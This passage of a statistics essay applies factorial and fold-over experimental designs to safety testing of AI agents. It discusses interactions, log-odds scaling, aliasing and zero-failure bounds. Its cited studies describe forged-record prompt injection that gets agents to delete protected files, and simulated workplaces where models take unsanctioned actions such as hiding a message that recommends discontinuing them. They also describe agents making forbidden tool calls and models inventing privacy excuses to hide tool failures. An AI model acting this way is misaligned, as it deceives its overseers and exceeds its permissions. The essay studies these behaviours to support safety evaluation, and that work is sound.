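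In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) reports a complete two-by-two experiment. Leong used forged records to instruct agents to delete files they were supposed to keep, and simulated the deletions. The experiment crossed a permissive or restrictive system prompt with a fixed attack wording or new wordings, with 200 trials per combination on each of five models. OpenAI's o4-mini tried to delete the files in 96% of trials with the permissive prompt and the fixed wording, 40.5% with the restrictive prompt and the fixed wording, and 0% with the new wordings under either prompt. The main effect of the permissive prompt and its interaction with the fixed wording are therefore both +27.75 points. Leong changed the user's request along with the system prompt, so the 27.75 points may not be due to the system prompt alone.

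Conflicting safety instructions suggest a different pattern, in which each instruction works alone but the two work less well together. In the extreme form, the agent fails when given both instructions or neither, which is the exactly-one pattern with the sign of the interaction reversed. The phishing agent showed a weaker form of this pattern, since it still did much better with both instructions than with neither.

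NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies of conventional software from 1999 to 2004, in which most failures involved one or two parameters, progressively fewer involved three or more, and nearly all involved six or fewer. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, conclude that testing every combination of n parameters is effectively exhaustive if no fault needs more than n, except in software that depends on complex sequences of events. A language model agent in a long conversation may well fall under that exception. An ordinary bug also tends to appear every time its conditions are met, whereas an agent may fail on only a small share of the requests that meet them, so testing the right combination once isn't enough.

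### Interactions that depend on the scale

Researchers often analyse yes-or-no outcomes in log-odds instead of percentages. The odds of a failure are p/(1 - p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Whether two settings interact can depend on this choice. Take an agent that fails on 1% of requests and two settings that each triple the odds:

| Settings on | Odds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
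| neither | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| either one | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| both | 9 to 99 | 8.3% |

Each setting adds log 3, about 1.1, to the log-odds whether or not the other is on, so the two don't interact on that scale. In percentages, a setting adds 1.9 points on its own and 5.4 points when the other is already on. The interaction is half the difference between these, or 1.7 points, compared with main effects of 3.7 points. On the percentage scale, an inert setting aliased with this interaction would therefore appear to add 1.7 points.

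*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that if two risk factors multiply the risk, their joint effect is more than the sum of their separate effects. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects additive. They warn against changing to a scale that nobody can interpret just to remove an interaction.

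The right scale depends on the question. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that psychologists care about response probabilities only as indicators of something underlying, such as memory. On that view, an interaction in the probabilities that a change of scale would remove is weak evidence, because it could come from how the underlying quantity translates into responses. Researchers who want to infer a model's underlying dispositions are in the same position, and Järviniemi and colleagues do report odds ratios.

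An operator dealing with the failures needs to know how many to expect. Berrington de González and Cox describe a similar decision about lung cancer. Compared with unexposed non-smokers, the risk was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 times for people with both exposures. The last figure would be 221.3 if the risks multiplied and 30.9 if they added. The data were consistent with addition, so smoking caused about the same number of extra cases per person with or without asbestos. A special programme to help asbestos workers stop smoking was therefore unnecessary, even though the two exposures interact strongly in log-odds.

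Sign reversals do not depend on the scale. If a setting raises the failure rate at one level of another setting and lowers it at the other level, any rescaling that preserves the order of the rates will leave one change positive and the other negative, so the interaction remains. The user prompt's effect reverses in this way in the phishing experiment.

Leong found that the same change in message layout had opposite effects on two models. When the conversation ended with a user's turn instead of a tool's output, the rate of forged deletions rose from 19.2% to 54.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but fell from 28.8% to 5.2% on GPT-4.1-mini. Averaged over eight models, the rate rose by only 4 percentage points. The layouts also differed in other ways, so the position of the last message may not be the cause.

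Conjunctions are a borderline case between removable and nonremovable interactions. Suppose the agent fails on 40% of requests when persona, tools and retrieval are combined, and on 1% otherwise. Rescaling only replaces these two rates with two other numbers, so the seven effects stay equal, at about 1.05 each in log-odds, and hierarchy is not restored. But tiny effects of the individual settings would be enough to make a two-setting conjunction removable. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) adds a category for interactions on the cusp between removable and nonremovable.

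Berrington de González and Cox also caution against treating only reversals as real interactions, because doing so would miss important removable ones. The jump from 2.9% to 8.3% in the table is removable, but an operator would still want to know about it.

### Aliasing in logistic models

Fitting log-odds does not separate fully aliased effects, because their columns are still identical. *Markov chain Monte Carlo tests for designed experiments* therefore requires logistic models for fractional designs to be consistent with the design's aliasing relations.

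Effects that are not aliased in a linear analysis can become partly aliased in a logistic one. Yang, Mandal and Majumdar (2011), in *Optimal Designs for 2^k Factorial Experiments with Binary Response*, give the information in such an experiment as X'WX, where W is a diagonal matrix of weights. For log-odds, the weight of a configuration is its number of responses times p(1 - p). If the omitted effects are small, the alias matrix becomes approximately

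(X₁'WX₁)⁻¹X₁'WX₂

JMP's *The Alias Matrix* gives a related form that includes the covariance matrix of the responses.

When all combinations have the same number of responses and the same failure rate, W cancels and the ordinary alias matrix returns. When the rates differ, columns that were orthogonal before weighting no longer are. In the example with tripled odds, the weights per response are 0.010, 0.029, 0.029 and 0.076. If a tester runs all four combinations and fits only the main effects, a linear analysis has no aliasing, but in the logistic analysis each estimated main effect includes about 0.48 times the omitted interaction. An interaction of 0.2 in log-odds would therefore add about 0.1 to each estimate.

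Leaving out a main effect can also distort an odds ratio. Take an agent whose failure rate is 10% with neither of two settings on, 50% with either one and 90% with both. Each setting multiplies the odds by nine and adds 40 points, so there is no interaction on either scale. A tester who ignores one setting sees average failure rates of 30% with the other off and 70% with it on. The difference is still 40 points, but the odds ratio has fallen from 9 to 5.4. The same thing happens in medicine. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) reports that randomisation keeps the treatment estimate unbiased when covariates are omitted from a linear model, but not when they are omitted from a logistic one.

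Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta describe aliasing as a property of particular weighted combinations of observations. In a linear analysis of a regular fraction, the design fixes the weights. In a logistic analysis, they depend on the failure rates and change with the results, so a tester can no longer compute the whole alias matrix before sampling.

The weights also affect which runs are best, because a response at a 50% failure rate gives about 25 times as much information about the log-odds as a response at 1%. Yang and colleagues show that the two halves of a three-factor design can therefore differ in efficiency, even though they are equally good in a linear analysis. They also show that the best set of runs is often not a regular fraction. To find that set, a tester has to guess the effects that the experiment is meant to measure. A tester who cares mainly about percentage points can avoid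 these complications by comparing average failure rates, to which the ordinary alias matrix applies exactly.

### Zero failures

At a true failure rate of 1%, 300 independent responses contain no failures with probability 0.99^300, about 5%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the probability is 0.999^300, about 74%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have seen no complications in n operations use 3/n as the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate. For 300 failure-free responses the limit is about 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free responses.

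A test can find no failures even when factors have large relative effects. Suppose the agent fails on 0.01% of requests and each of two settings triples the odds, so the rate with both is about nine times the baseline. A tester who samples 300 responses at each of the four configurations will see no failures about 62% of the time. The estimates of both main effects and the interaction would then be exactly zero, and so would their standard errors under the usual formula. A logistic fit breaks down because the log-odds of a zero rate are minus infinity. A Bayesian prior keeps the estimates finite, but with no failures their size depends heavily on the prior. Three of Leong's five models had rates so close to zero that the interaction of system prompt and attack wording could not be identified.

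When no failures are observed, pooling trials across configurations bounds only the average failure rate. In *Invitations to Search*, GPT-4.1 exploited nothing in 1,850 trials, which puts the upper limit for its average rate at about 0.16%. Divided equally among the 37 prompt conditions, the trials come to 50 each, which puts the upper limit for any single condition at about 6%. A condition with a true rate of 4% would still show no failures in 50 trials 13% of the time.

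Testers who observe no failures often make the evaluation more provocative, which can create false effects. Järviniemi and colleagues typically found no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests and had to modify them. They note that if a researcher adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall through regression to the mean alone. To reduce this problem, they tested their modifications on randomly chosen combinations of factors.

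The test itself can also produce a zero. Leong's first count recorded GPT-5.5 as making no deletions in 500 trials, but every trial had ended in an error before the model could answer. For the set of attacks that named no directory, the original scoring rule counted a deletion only if the model named the protected directory or something inside it. o3's rate was 0% under that rule, but 2.7% when Leong also counted deletions of a parent directory. Leong also checked whether models would delete files when they had permission. In one message layout, Gemini 3 Flash Preview made none of 50 authorised deletions, so its 0% rate on the forged ones is not evidence that it resists them.

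## Evidence on prompts, tools and retrieval

Relying on sparsity, hierarchy or heredity when testing a language model agent requires evidence from language models, which is much scarcer than evidence from industry. Most safety studies vary only one or two deployment settings, and those that vary more tend to fit statistical models without interaction terms.

### Twelve factors without interactions

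The largest data set comes from AISI. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing it. The 12 factors have between two and eight levels, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. The researchers drew each factor's level at random, independently of the others, and fitted a logistic regression:

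log-odds of unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + ... + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for each model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor. Leaving out interaction terms means assuming that a factor shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the levels of the other factors.

Four factors had the largest effects: whether the system prompt gave the model a goal, whether that goal clashed with what people at the company wanted, whether the prompt discouraged misaligned actions, and whether it encouraged independence or consultation. These four are a third of the factors, slightly less than the 41% of main effects that Li found active in industry.

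The researchers ran one exploratory test for interactions, checking whether "action efficacy" (whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything) mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was going to review its actions, or with particular instructions about reasoning. They found nothing significant and didn't test further because estimates of interactions are less certain, interactions are probably smaller than main effects, and many would probably average out over models and environments.

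The first reason is true of these data, but largely because of how the researchers sampled. In a balanced two-level design, an interaction has the same standard error as a main effect. Here the researchers more often sampled the levels they expected to produce more unsanctioned behaviour. The action was ineffective in only 15% of samples and the goal instruction was absent in only 11%, so only about 1.7% of samples combined the two. If all responses were equally variable, the estimate of that interaction would have five times the variance that an even split would give.

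A pooled estimate of interactions is likely to be small because they can average out across agents, but this doesn't make the interactions in any particular agent smaller. Main effects can average out too. For example, adding irrelevant content to the environment made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, and made almost no difference to Google's.

The third reason is effect hierarchy, but the exploratory test provides little support for it. Action efficacy had only a small main effect, and in Li's industrial data interactions were much rarer when only one parent factor was active than when both were. Interactions were most likely among the four factors with large effects, but the test didn't include those pairs. One of them seems especially likely to interact, because a conflict with the model's goal should matter more when the prompt has assigned it one.

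That same pair shows how uneven sampling affects the main effects. If factor B is high in a share q of the samples, a linear analysis without interactions estimates the effect of A as

ME(A) + (2q - 1) × INT(A,B)

The goal instruction was present in 89% of samples, so the estimated effect of goal conflict would contain 0.78 of the interaction between goal conflict and the goal instruction. A logistic analysis behaves similarly. An analyst can remove this partial aliasing by adding the interaction to the model, because the data include all four combinations of the two factors.

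One set of interactions is visible in the published results. In one environment, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of graphics processors, and the unsanctioned action is failing to send it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of 2,498 samples, but the Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send it without a goal conflict. Any other setting can therefore change Sonnet's failure rate only when there is a conflict. As with failures that require a tool, the setting's main effect and its interaction with goal conflict are about equal in percentage points, so effect hierarchy fails on that scale for every other setting that matters in this environment. The failures may be harmless, since the model often asked the user for clarification before sending anything.

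Järviniemi and colleagues also checked how much their additive model misses. For a few pairs of language model and environment, they sampled 30 responses at each of many configurations to estimate the best that any formula based on the settings could do at predicting behaviour. An additive model with some extra environment-specific settings captured about half of what was predictable, on average. The version with only the 12 main factors often captured much less.

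Interactions could account for much of the missing half, but so could things that neither version includes. In one environment, for example, the random choice of which transcripts to show the model had large effects. The estimates are also rough, since one of them exceeded 100%. Even if interactions account for all of the missing half, each could still be smaller than the main effects, because 12 factors form 66 pairs. Small interactions could still mislead someone using a resolution III design, where several can add up in one estimate.

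The code and transcripts are public, so anyone could look for these interactions. Including all 66 pairs of factors would take 734 extra terms, too many for most of the 253 combinations of model and environment, which have about 2,500 responses each and often no unsanctioned actions. The six pairs among the four large factors need only 33 terms, and fewer if the analyst groups similar instructions. It would be best to fit these terms separately for each model and environment where behaviour varies enough, and pool the estimates only afterwards.

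### The same setting on different models

Three other studies show how much pooling over models can hide.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work, often by calling it several times for one answer. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first copy's answer. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers them in separate calls and combines the answers. The 60,112 responses cover four benchmarks, which measure bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

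In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and counted how often the models attempted forbidden tool calls. They compared a neutral system prompt with one that added a safety instruction and one that encouraged tool use. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 11 models that accept images, with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition.

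The table below uses the published rates for each model. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the effect across models. With two models, the spread would equal the size of the interaction between the setting and the model, so comparing it with the average effect is reasonable.

| Setting added | Models | Average change in failure rate (points) | Spread (points) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
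| Safety instruction (Cartagena and Teixeira) | 6 | -28.2 | 10.2 | -42 to -15 |
| Encouragement to use tools (Cartagena and Teixeira) | 6 | +2.3 | 14.4 | -29 to +15 |
| Image tools (Takehi and colleagues) | 11 | +5.7 | 3.1 | +2.3 to +12.6 |
| Map-reduce (Gringras) | 6 | +7.0 | 6.6 | -0.9 to +15.5 |
| Critic (Gringras) | 6 | +0.8 | 2.7 | -3.8 to +3.9 |
| ReAct (Gringras) | 6 | +0.8 | 1.9 | -2.4 to +2.8 |

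Sampling noise adds to every spread, perhaps by 1 point in the last two rows, so the differences there are less certain than they look.

The safety instruction and the image tools fit the effect hierarchy principle well. The safety instruction helped every model, and the image tools made every model worse on all three of the study's benchmarks. For map-reduce, the average and the spread are about equal. In the other rows, the spread is larger than the average.

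The result in the second row depends on one model. Encouraging tool use raised the failure rate of five models by 5 to 15 points but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 29 points. The prompt unexpectedly made DeepSeek use tools less. It made no tool calls in 35% of interactions, up from 7% with the neutral prompt, and an agent that calls no tools can't make a forbidden call. Among interactions with at least one call, the share that were safe rose only from 14% to 22%. This comparison helps explain the reversal, but it isn't a corrected estimate of the prompt's effect, because the prompt changed which interactions had tool calls.

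Averages over benchmarks can hide still more variation between models. On sycophancy alone, map-reduce had a pooled effect of only 0.4 points, but it raised the share of sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered it by 18.8 for Llama 4. For those two models, the main effect of map-reduce on the failure rate is -1.0 points and its interaction with the model is 17.8. Gringras chose these two because they were furthest apart, which exaggerates the typical difference. However, with about 500 questions per model in each condition, the standard error of each change is at most about 3 points, so noise can't explain the reversal.

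Some of these interactions may come from the test format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it splits a question. On a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. An operator whose users never ask multiple-choice questions might see a very different effect.

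If a tester studies one model at a time, interactions between the model and other factors aren't aliased with the effects being estimated. They matter when the tester uses results from one model to decide which settings to leave out of another model's tests. For example, someone who had screened only DeepSeek would have concluded that encouraging tool use makes agents safer.

### Two settings of the same agent

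To assess aliasing within one experiment, we need to know how settings of the same agent combine. Takehi and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with five proprietary models. They crossed tool availability with prompt structure (minimal or more detailed) and measured how often the models failed to refuse.

| Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| Structured | 22.1% | 26.3% |

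The main effect of tools is +4.0 points, the main effect of prompt structure is +0.3, and the interaction is +0.2. Combining the published margins of error gives a 95% interval of roughly -0.1 to +0.5 for the interaction, so the two settings are nearly additive on average. But additivity is easy to satisfy here because prompt structure had almost no effect. By contrast, the phishing agent, whose second security instruction backfired, had prompts that addressed the failure directly. Averaging over five models could also hide differences between them.

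One of Gringras's experiments gives a similar result with the same weakness. Gringras crossed question format (multiple-choice or open-ended) with the use of a scaffold that sends the whole question to three model calls and combines their answers. The open-ended format had a main effect of +6.2 points on the score, while the scaffold's main effect and the interaction were each -0.3. But the +6.2 averages very different effects, including a 19.6-point rise in sycophancy scores and a 9.2-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

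The critic scaffold interacted more strongly with the kind of question. Some questions in the bias benchmark can't be answered from the passage, and the right response is to say so. On these, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. On questions that the passage does answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. With both kinds weighted equally, the critic's main effect is -7.6 points and its interaction with the kind of question is 9.4 points. A tester who used only unanswerable questions would have concluded that the critic helps.

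Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment could reveal many more interactions. It tested every combination of the system prompts, two wordings of each request, six fields, six models and three forms of monitoring, so none of these effects is aliased with another. The published analysis covers only some of these interactions. For GPT-5.2, naming the tool in the request instead of only describing the task raised the rate of forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in three fields and lowered it by 19 points in human resources. The reversal is uncertain because each of those rates comes from 63 runs of only seven scenarios. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the 19-point drop would be about 9 points.

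They also tested a monitor that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from what the tools return. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, but it reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 points with the neutral prompt and by 2 to 13 with the safety instruction. This interaction is unsurprising, since the safety instruction left fewer leaks to prevent.

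### When a failure needs a tool

Some studies compare agents with text-only models. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two open-weight models to transfer money under a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting larger payments, and varied how they framed the request. The table gives the share of cases in which a model with a transfer tool broke the rules or tried to.

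| Framing of the request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, e.g. "an internal correction" | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without the tool, a model can't make a forbidden transfer, so all these rates would be zero. The interaction between tool and framing therefore follows from the definition of the failure, and we can't use it to determine whether having a tool changes how a model treats the rules.

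The models' written responses are more informative, since a model can recommend breaking the rules with or without a tool. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly in text-only settings, but their results include text violations by Mistral in 2% of authority cases, 18% of arithmetic cases and 18% of emergency cases. Mistral's emergency rate was thus 18% with or without the tool, while its ambiguity rate rose from apparently zero without the tool to 76% with it. This comparison is loose because advice and transfers are different measures, but it suggests an interaction that doesn't follow from the definition alone.

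The framings also interacted with the model. Compared with a plain request, an emergency framing lowered Llama's violation rate by 51 points and raised Mistral's by 18. The main effect of the emergency framing is -16.5 points, the average difference between the models is 28.5, and the interaction is 34.5, larger than either.

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested four models with 12 business tools that returned empty or broken data without an error message. The models sometimes invented a privacy or policy reason for not answering instead of reporting a technical problem. This happened in 1 of 396 usable runs with a neutral system prompt and in 15 of 380 with a prompt that emphasised privacy and security. Nine of the 15 involved the tool for fetching medical records, and none involved the financial or operational tools.

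These refusals seem to require both a safety prompt and a sensitive tool. With at most 64 runs under the safety prompt, the medical tool's rate was at least 14%, compared with 3.9% across all tools. The interaction is clear in percentage points because almost no tool produced such refusals under the neutral prompt.

The data can't show whether the prompt and the tool interact on the log-odds scale. The medical tool may already have been the most prone to these refusals under the neutral prompt, at rates too low to observe, and the safety prompt may have multiplied the odds equally for every tool. Singh did not run a formal test for an interaction, and such a test would have very little power with only one refusal in the neutral condition. Besides its own name, each tool also had its own description and set of requests.

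### Retrieval settings

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) is the closest study to a large screening experiment with interactions. It varied eight parts of a retrieval system, each with two to five options, for a total of 30,720 combinations. It measured how well the system found relevant documents and how faithful its answers were to them. Neither outcome is a measure of safety, but operators of agents choose these settings.

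Levy and colleagues used a D-optimal design, in which a computer searches for the set of runs that makes the estimates jointly most precise. They planned 242 runs to estimate 232 unknowns, which are the mean, 22 terms for main effects and 209 for two-way interactions. This plan would have kept every two-way interaction distinct. They then dropped 63 runs that used one slow option, and another 12 failed. Without the slow option there are still 212 unknowns, too many for the remaining 167 runs to separate.

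They therefore calculated the share of variation associated with each effect separately, and these shares overlap. For finding documents, the largest main effects were the embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching (16%), enrichment, which adds context to passages before indexing (14%), and reranking, which reorders the results (9%). Two of the 28 pairs of settings, embedding with reranking (11%) and embedding with enrichment (10%), had interactions that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

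This is close to what an industrial statistician would expect. Three of the eight main effects stand out, as do two of the 28 interactions (7%, compared with Li's 11%). Both factors in each of these interactions also have active main effects. Hierarchy holds only roughly, because both interactions are slightly larger than the main effect of reranking.

For faithfulness, the two largest main effects were query augmentation, which rewrites or expands the user's question (22%), and a gate that checks evidence or drafts before the final answer (22%). Their interaction appeared almost as large, at 20%. When Levy and colleagues then ran all 20 combinations of these two settings, the interaction's share fell to 3.3%. The two figures are slightly different statistics, but aliasing could easily have produced a drop like this, because the earlier figure could include parts of other effects. The interaction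 was still statistically significant in the second experiment, where one combination scored 4.7 points above the additive prediction and another scored 4.1 below.

Levy and colleagues also tested directly whether the effects of separate changes add up. If they did, the three best single changes for finding documents would together have produced a 47% improvement, but the system with all three improved by only 17%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted improvement. The components seem to overlap in function, as the two security prompts did for the phishing agent. Part of the shortfall may also be regression to the mean, because the largest measured gains are the most likely to be overestimates.

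For faithfulness, the results of four changes tested singly predicted a 28% improvement, and the best complete system in the study improved by 32%. This is weaker evidence of additivity than the similar figures suggest, because luck may have raised the top system's score and the 32% doesn't directly test those four changes together.

### How the assumptions fare

The table summarises how each study bears on the three assumptions. For heredity, "weak only" means the study found a large interaction with one active parent and one nearly inert parent.

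| Study | Sparsity | Hierarchy | Heredity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Four of 12 factors stood out | Fails in one environment, otherwise hardly tested | Not tested among the large factors |
| Gringras | Too few settings | Fails for map-reduce on sycophancy | Weak only |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Too few settings | Holds for the safety instruction, fails for encouraging tool use | Weak only |
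| Takehi and colleagues | Too few settings | Holds | Tools and prompt structure did not interact |
| Yu and colleagues | Too few settings | Fails for emergency framing and model | Strong form holds |
| Singh | Too few settings | Fails in percentage points, unknown in log-odds | Strong form holds in percentage points |
| Levy and colleagues | Holds for finding documents | Roughly holds | Strong form holds |

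Sparsity has the best support, although only two studies varied enough settings to test it. In both, about a third of the factors accounted for most of the large effects. The evidence that few interactions are active is weaker, because it comes from one study of answer quality whose strict significance test would miss moderate interactions.

Hierarchy is much less reliable. It held for an instruction aimed directly at the failure and for tools that weakened refusals in every model tested. It failed for settings that change how an agent works, such as a scaffold or encouragement to use tools, because these helped in some cases and hurt in others. So if a resolution III design gives a large estimate for an explicit safety instruction, the main effect is a reasonable guess for its source, but that guess is much riskier for a scaffold or a tool setting.

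Weak heredity held wherever a study could test it, but strong heredity did not. Strong heredity, which requires both parent factors to be active, would have excluded the sycophancy reversal, DeepSeek's response to the tool-encouraging prompt, and the phishing agent's interaction on Gemini 3 Flash. Weak heredity has not been tested rigorously, though, because only Levy and colleagues examined every pair of settings. The other studies mostly looked for interactions where there was already a reason to expect one, so they would probably have missed a pair of settings that matter only when they don't match.

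Published studies also report interactions selectively. Researchers highlight striking ones, such as the gap between Opus and Llama 4, and rarely list the pairs of factors that turned out to be additive. But many pool their data over models and tasks, which hides interactions. Selective highlighting is least likely in tests that researchers specified in advance, but there are few of these. Gringras preregistered tests of whether scaffold effects differ between models and between benchmarks, and both gave overwhelming evidence that they do. Levy and colleagues predicted that interactions among retrieval settings would explain at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, but their data did not confirm this.

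## Fold-over: repeating the runs with signs reversed

The eight-run design for seven settings made failures caused by the persona and the tools together look like an effect of memory. A tester who suspects a mistake like this can keep the first eight runs and add eight more, each repeating one of the originals with every on/off setting reversed. Statisticians call the second set a fold-over, or a full fold-over if, as here, it reverses every factor.

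### Why reversing every sign works

If a, c and e are the codes of persona, tools and memory in one run, the product ace changes sign in the reversed run, because (-a)(-c)(-e) = -ace. The columns for E and AC therefore agree in one run of each pair and disagree in the other, so they are no longer aliased over all the runs together. The same argument applies to any main effect and any two-way interaction, whatever the first set of runs was. Box and Hunter credit this rule to a 1951 paper by Box and K. B. Wilson. *Powerful Foldover Designs* adds that a fold-over keeps main effects from being aliased with quadratic effects, which matters for a setting with more than two levels, such as sampling temperature.

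In a regular design, reversing every sign multiplies a word of n letters by (-1)^n. Words with an odd number of letters change from +1 to -1 and drop out of the defining relation, while words with an even number stay. The eight-run design has seven words of three letters, seven of four and one of seven. After the fold-over only the four-letter words remain:

I = ABCG = BCDE = ACDF = ABEF = ADEG = BDFG = CEFG

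The 16 runs therefore form a design of resolution IV.

### Memory again

This example uses the same agent, except that the persona and the tools together add 24 points to the failure rate instead of 16. Their interaction and each of their main effects are then +12 points. The safety instruction still lowers the rate by 4 points, and memory still has no effect. The first eight failure rates are the same as before, except that run 6 rises to 30% and run 8 to 26%. Run 9 below reverses the signs of run 1, run 10 reverses those of run 2, and so on.

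| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | 26% |
| 10 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | 2% |
| 11 | +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | 30% |
| 12 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 6% |
| 13 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | 2% |
| 14 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | 2% |
| 15 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | 6% |
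| 16 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 6% |

The first eight runs give an estimate of +12 points for memory. The second eight give

(2 + 6 + 2 + 6)/4 - (26 + 30 + 2 + 6)/4 = 4 - 16 = -12 points

Memory was on in both first-round runs that combined the persona with tools, and off in both such runs in the second round. If we ignore interactions of three or more factors, the first round's estimate for memory is E + AC + BG + DF = 12, and the second round's is E - AC - BG - DF = -12. Half their sum is the main effect of memory, E = ½(12 - 12) = 0, and half their difference is the sum of the interactions, AC + BG + DF = ½(12 + 12) = 12.

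| Setting | First eight runs | Second eight runs | Half the sum (main effect) | Half the difference | Interactions in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +12 | +12 | +12 | 0 | BD + CE + FG |
| Safety instruction | -4 | -4 | -4 | 0 | AD + CF + EG |
| Tools | +12 | +12 | +12 | 0 | AE + BF + DG |
| Retrieval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AB + CG + EF |
| Memory | +12 | -12 | 0 | +12 | AC + BG + DF |
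| Confirmation step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AG + BC + DE |
| Long conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AF + BE + CD |

The tester can now rule out memory's main effect as the source of the 12 points, but they could still come from any of the three interactions in its alias chain. Strong heredity favours persona × tools, the only one whose factors both have active main effects. The second round also improves precision, since every estimate in the last two numerical columns uses all 16 runs and has half the variance of an estimate from eight.

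The two halves of the web-fetching experiment are also mirror images. For Granite, combining them gives, apart from rounding, A = ½(-23.5 - 2.4) = -12.9 and BC = ½(-23.5 + 2.4) = -10.5, the same values as the full experiment.

Box and Hunter describe the same problem in a factory. A new production unit took far too long to filter its product, so the engineers tested seven possible causes in eight runs. Three estimates stood out: -10.9 minutes for using well water, -16.6 for a higher temperature and -22.8 for adding caustic soda more slowly. These three factors formed a word, as persona, tools and memory do, so one of the estimates could have come from an interaction between the other two factors. In the reversed runs, the temperature estimate changed from -16.6 to +15.8. Its main effect was therefore -0.4, and the chain containing water × caustic soda came to -16.2.

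The engineers then tried well water and slow addition with everything else as usual, got filtration times of about 40 minutes, and adopted the change. This fixed the problem but didn't show which interaction was responsible. The other two candidates were raw material × filter cloth and holding time × recycling. All four of those factors were at their low levels in the new trials, so both products were +1. The product for water and caustic soda, both at their high levels, was also +1, so all three explanations predict about 43 minutes.

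A full fold-over also leaves main effects aliased with three-way interactions. When the agent failed only with persona, tools and retrieval all on, each of the seven settings appeared to add 10 points in the first eight runs. Folding reduces the apparent effects of the safety instruction, memory and long conversations to zero. The confirmation step still appears to add 10 points because it forms the word ACDF with the three real causes, and folding doesn't remove words with an even number of letters.

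### Reversing only some of the signs

The tester can also reverse a single factor. Li and Lin (2003), in *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs*, use the general rule that a word remains if the second round reverses an even number of its letters. Reversing one factor therefore removes every word that contains it. This frees the factor's main effect and all its two-way interactions from aliasing with other main effects and two-way interactions.

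Suppose the tester had reversed only the persona in the second round. The estimate for memory would have changed from E + AC + BG + DF to E - AC + BG + DF, and half the difference would have been AC alone, at +12 points. This would have identified the interaction, which the full fold-over did not. But the memory estimate would still include BG and DF, and the other five main effects would each still be aliased with two interactions instead of three. Reversing one factor makes sense when the tester already suspects that it interacts with another, and reversing all of them makes sense when any of the main-effect estimates might be wrong.

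There are 128 ways to choose which of the seven factors' signs to reverse, but Box and Hunter note that these choices produce only 16 different sets of runs. For example, reversing the persona gives the same eight configurations as reversing retrieval, memory and long conversation together, because those are the three columns built from the persona column.

One of the 16 sets repeats the original eight runs, and a full fold-over of a resolution IV design can also repeat its original runs. If every word in the defining relation has an even number of letters, as in the 16-run design above, reversing every sign only reorders the runs and doesn't separate any aliased effects.

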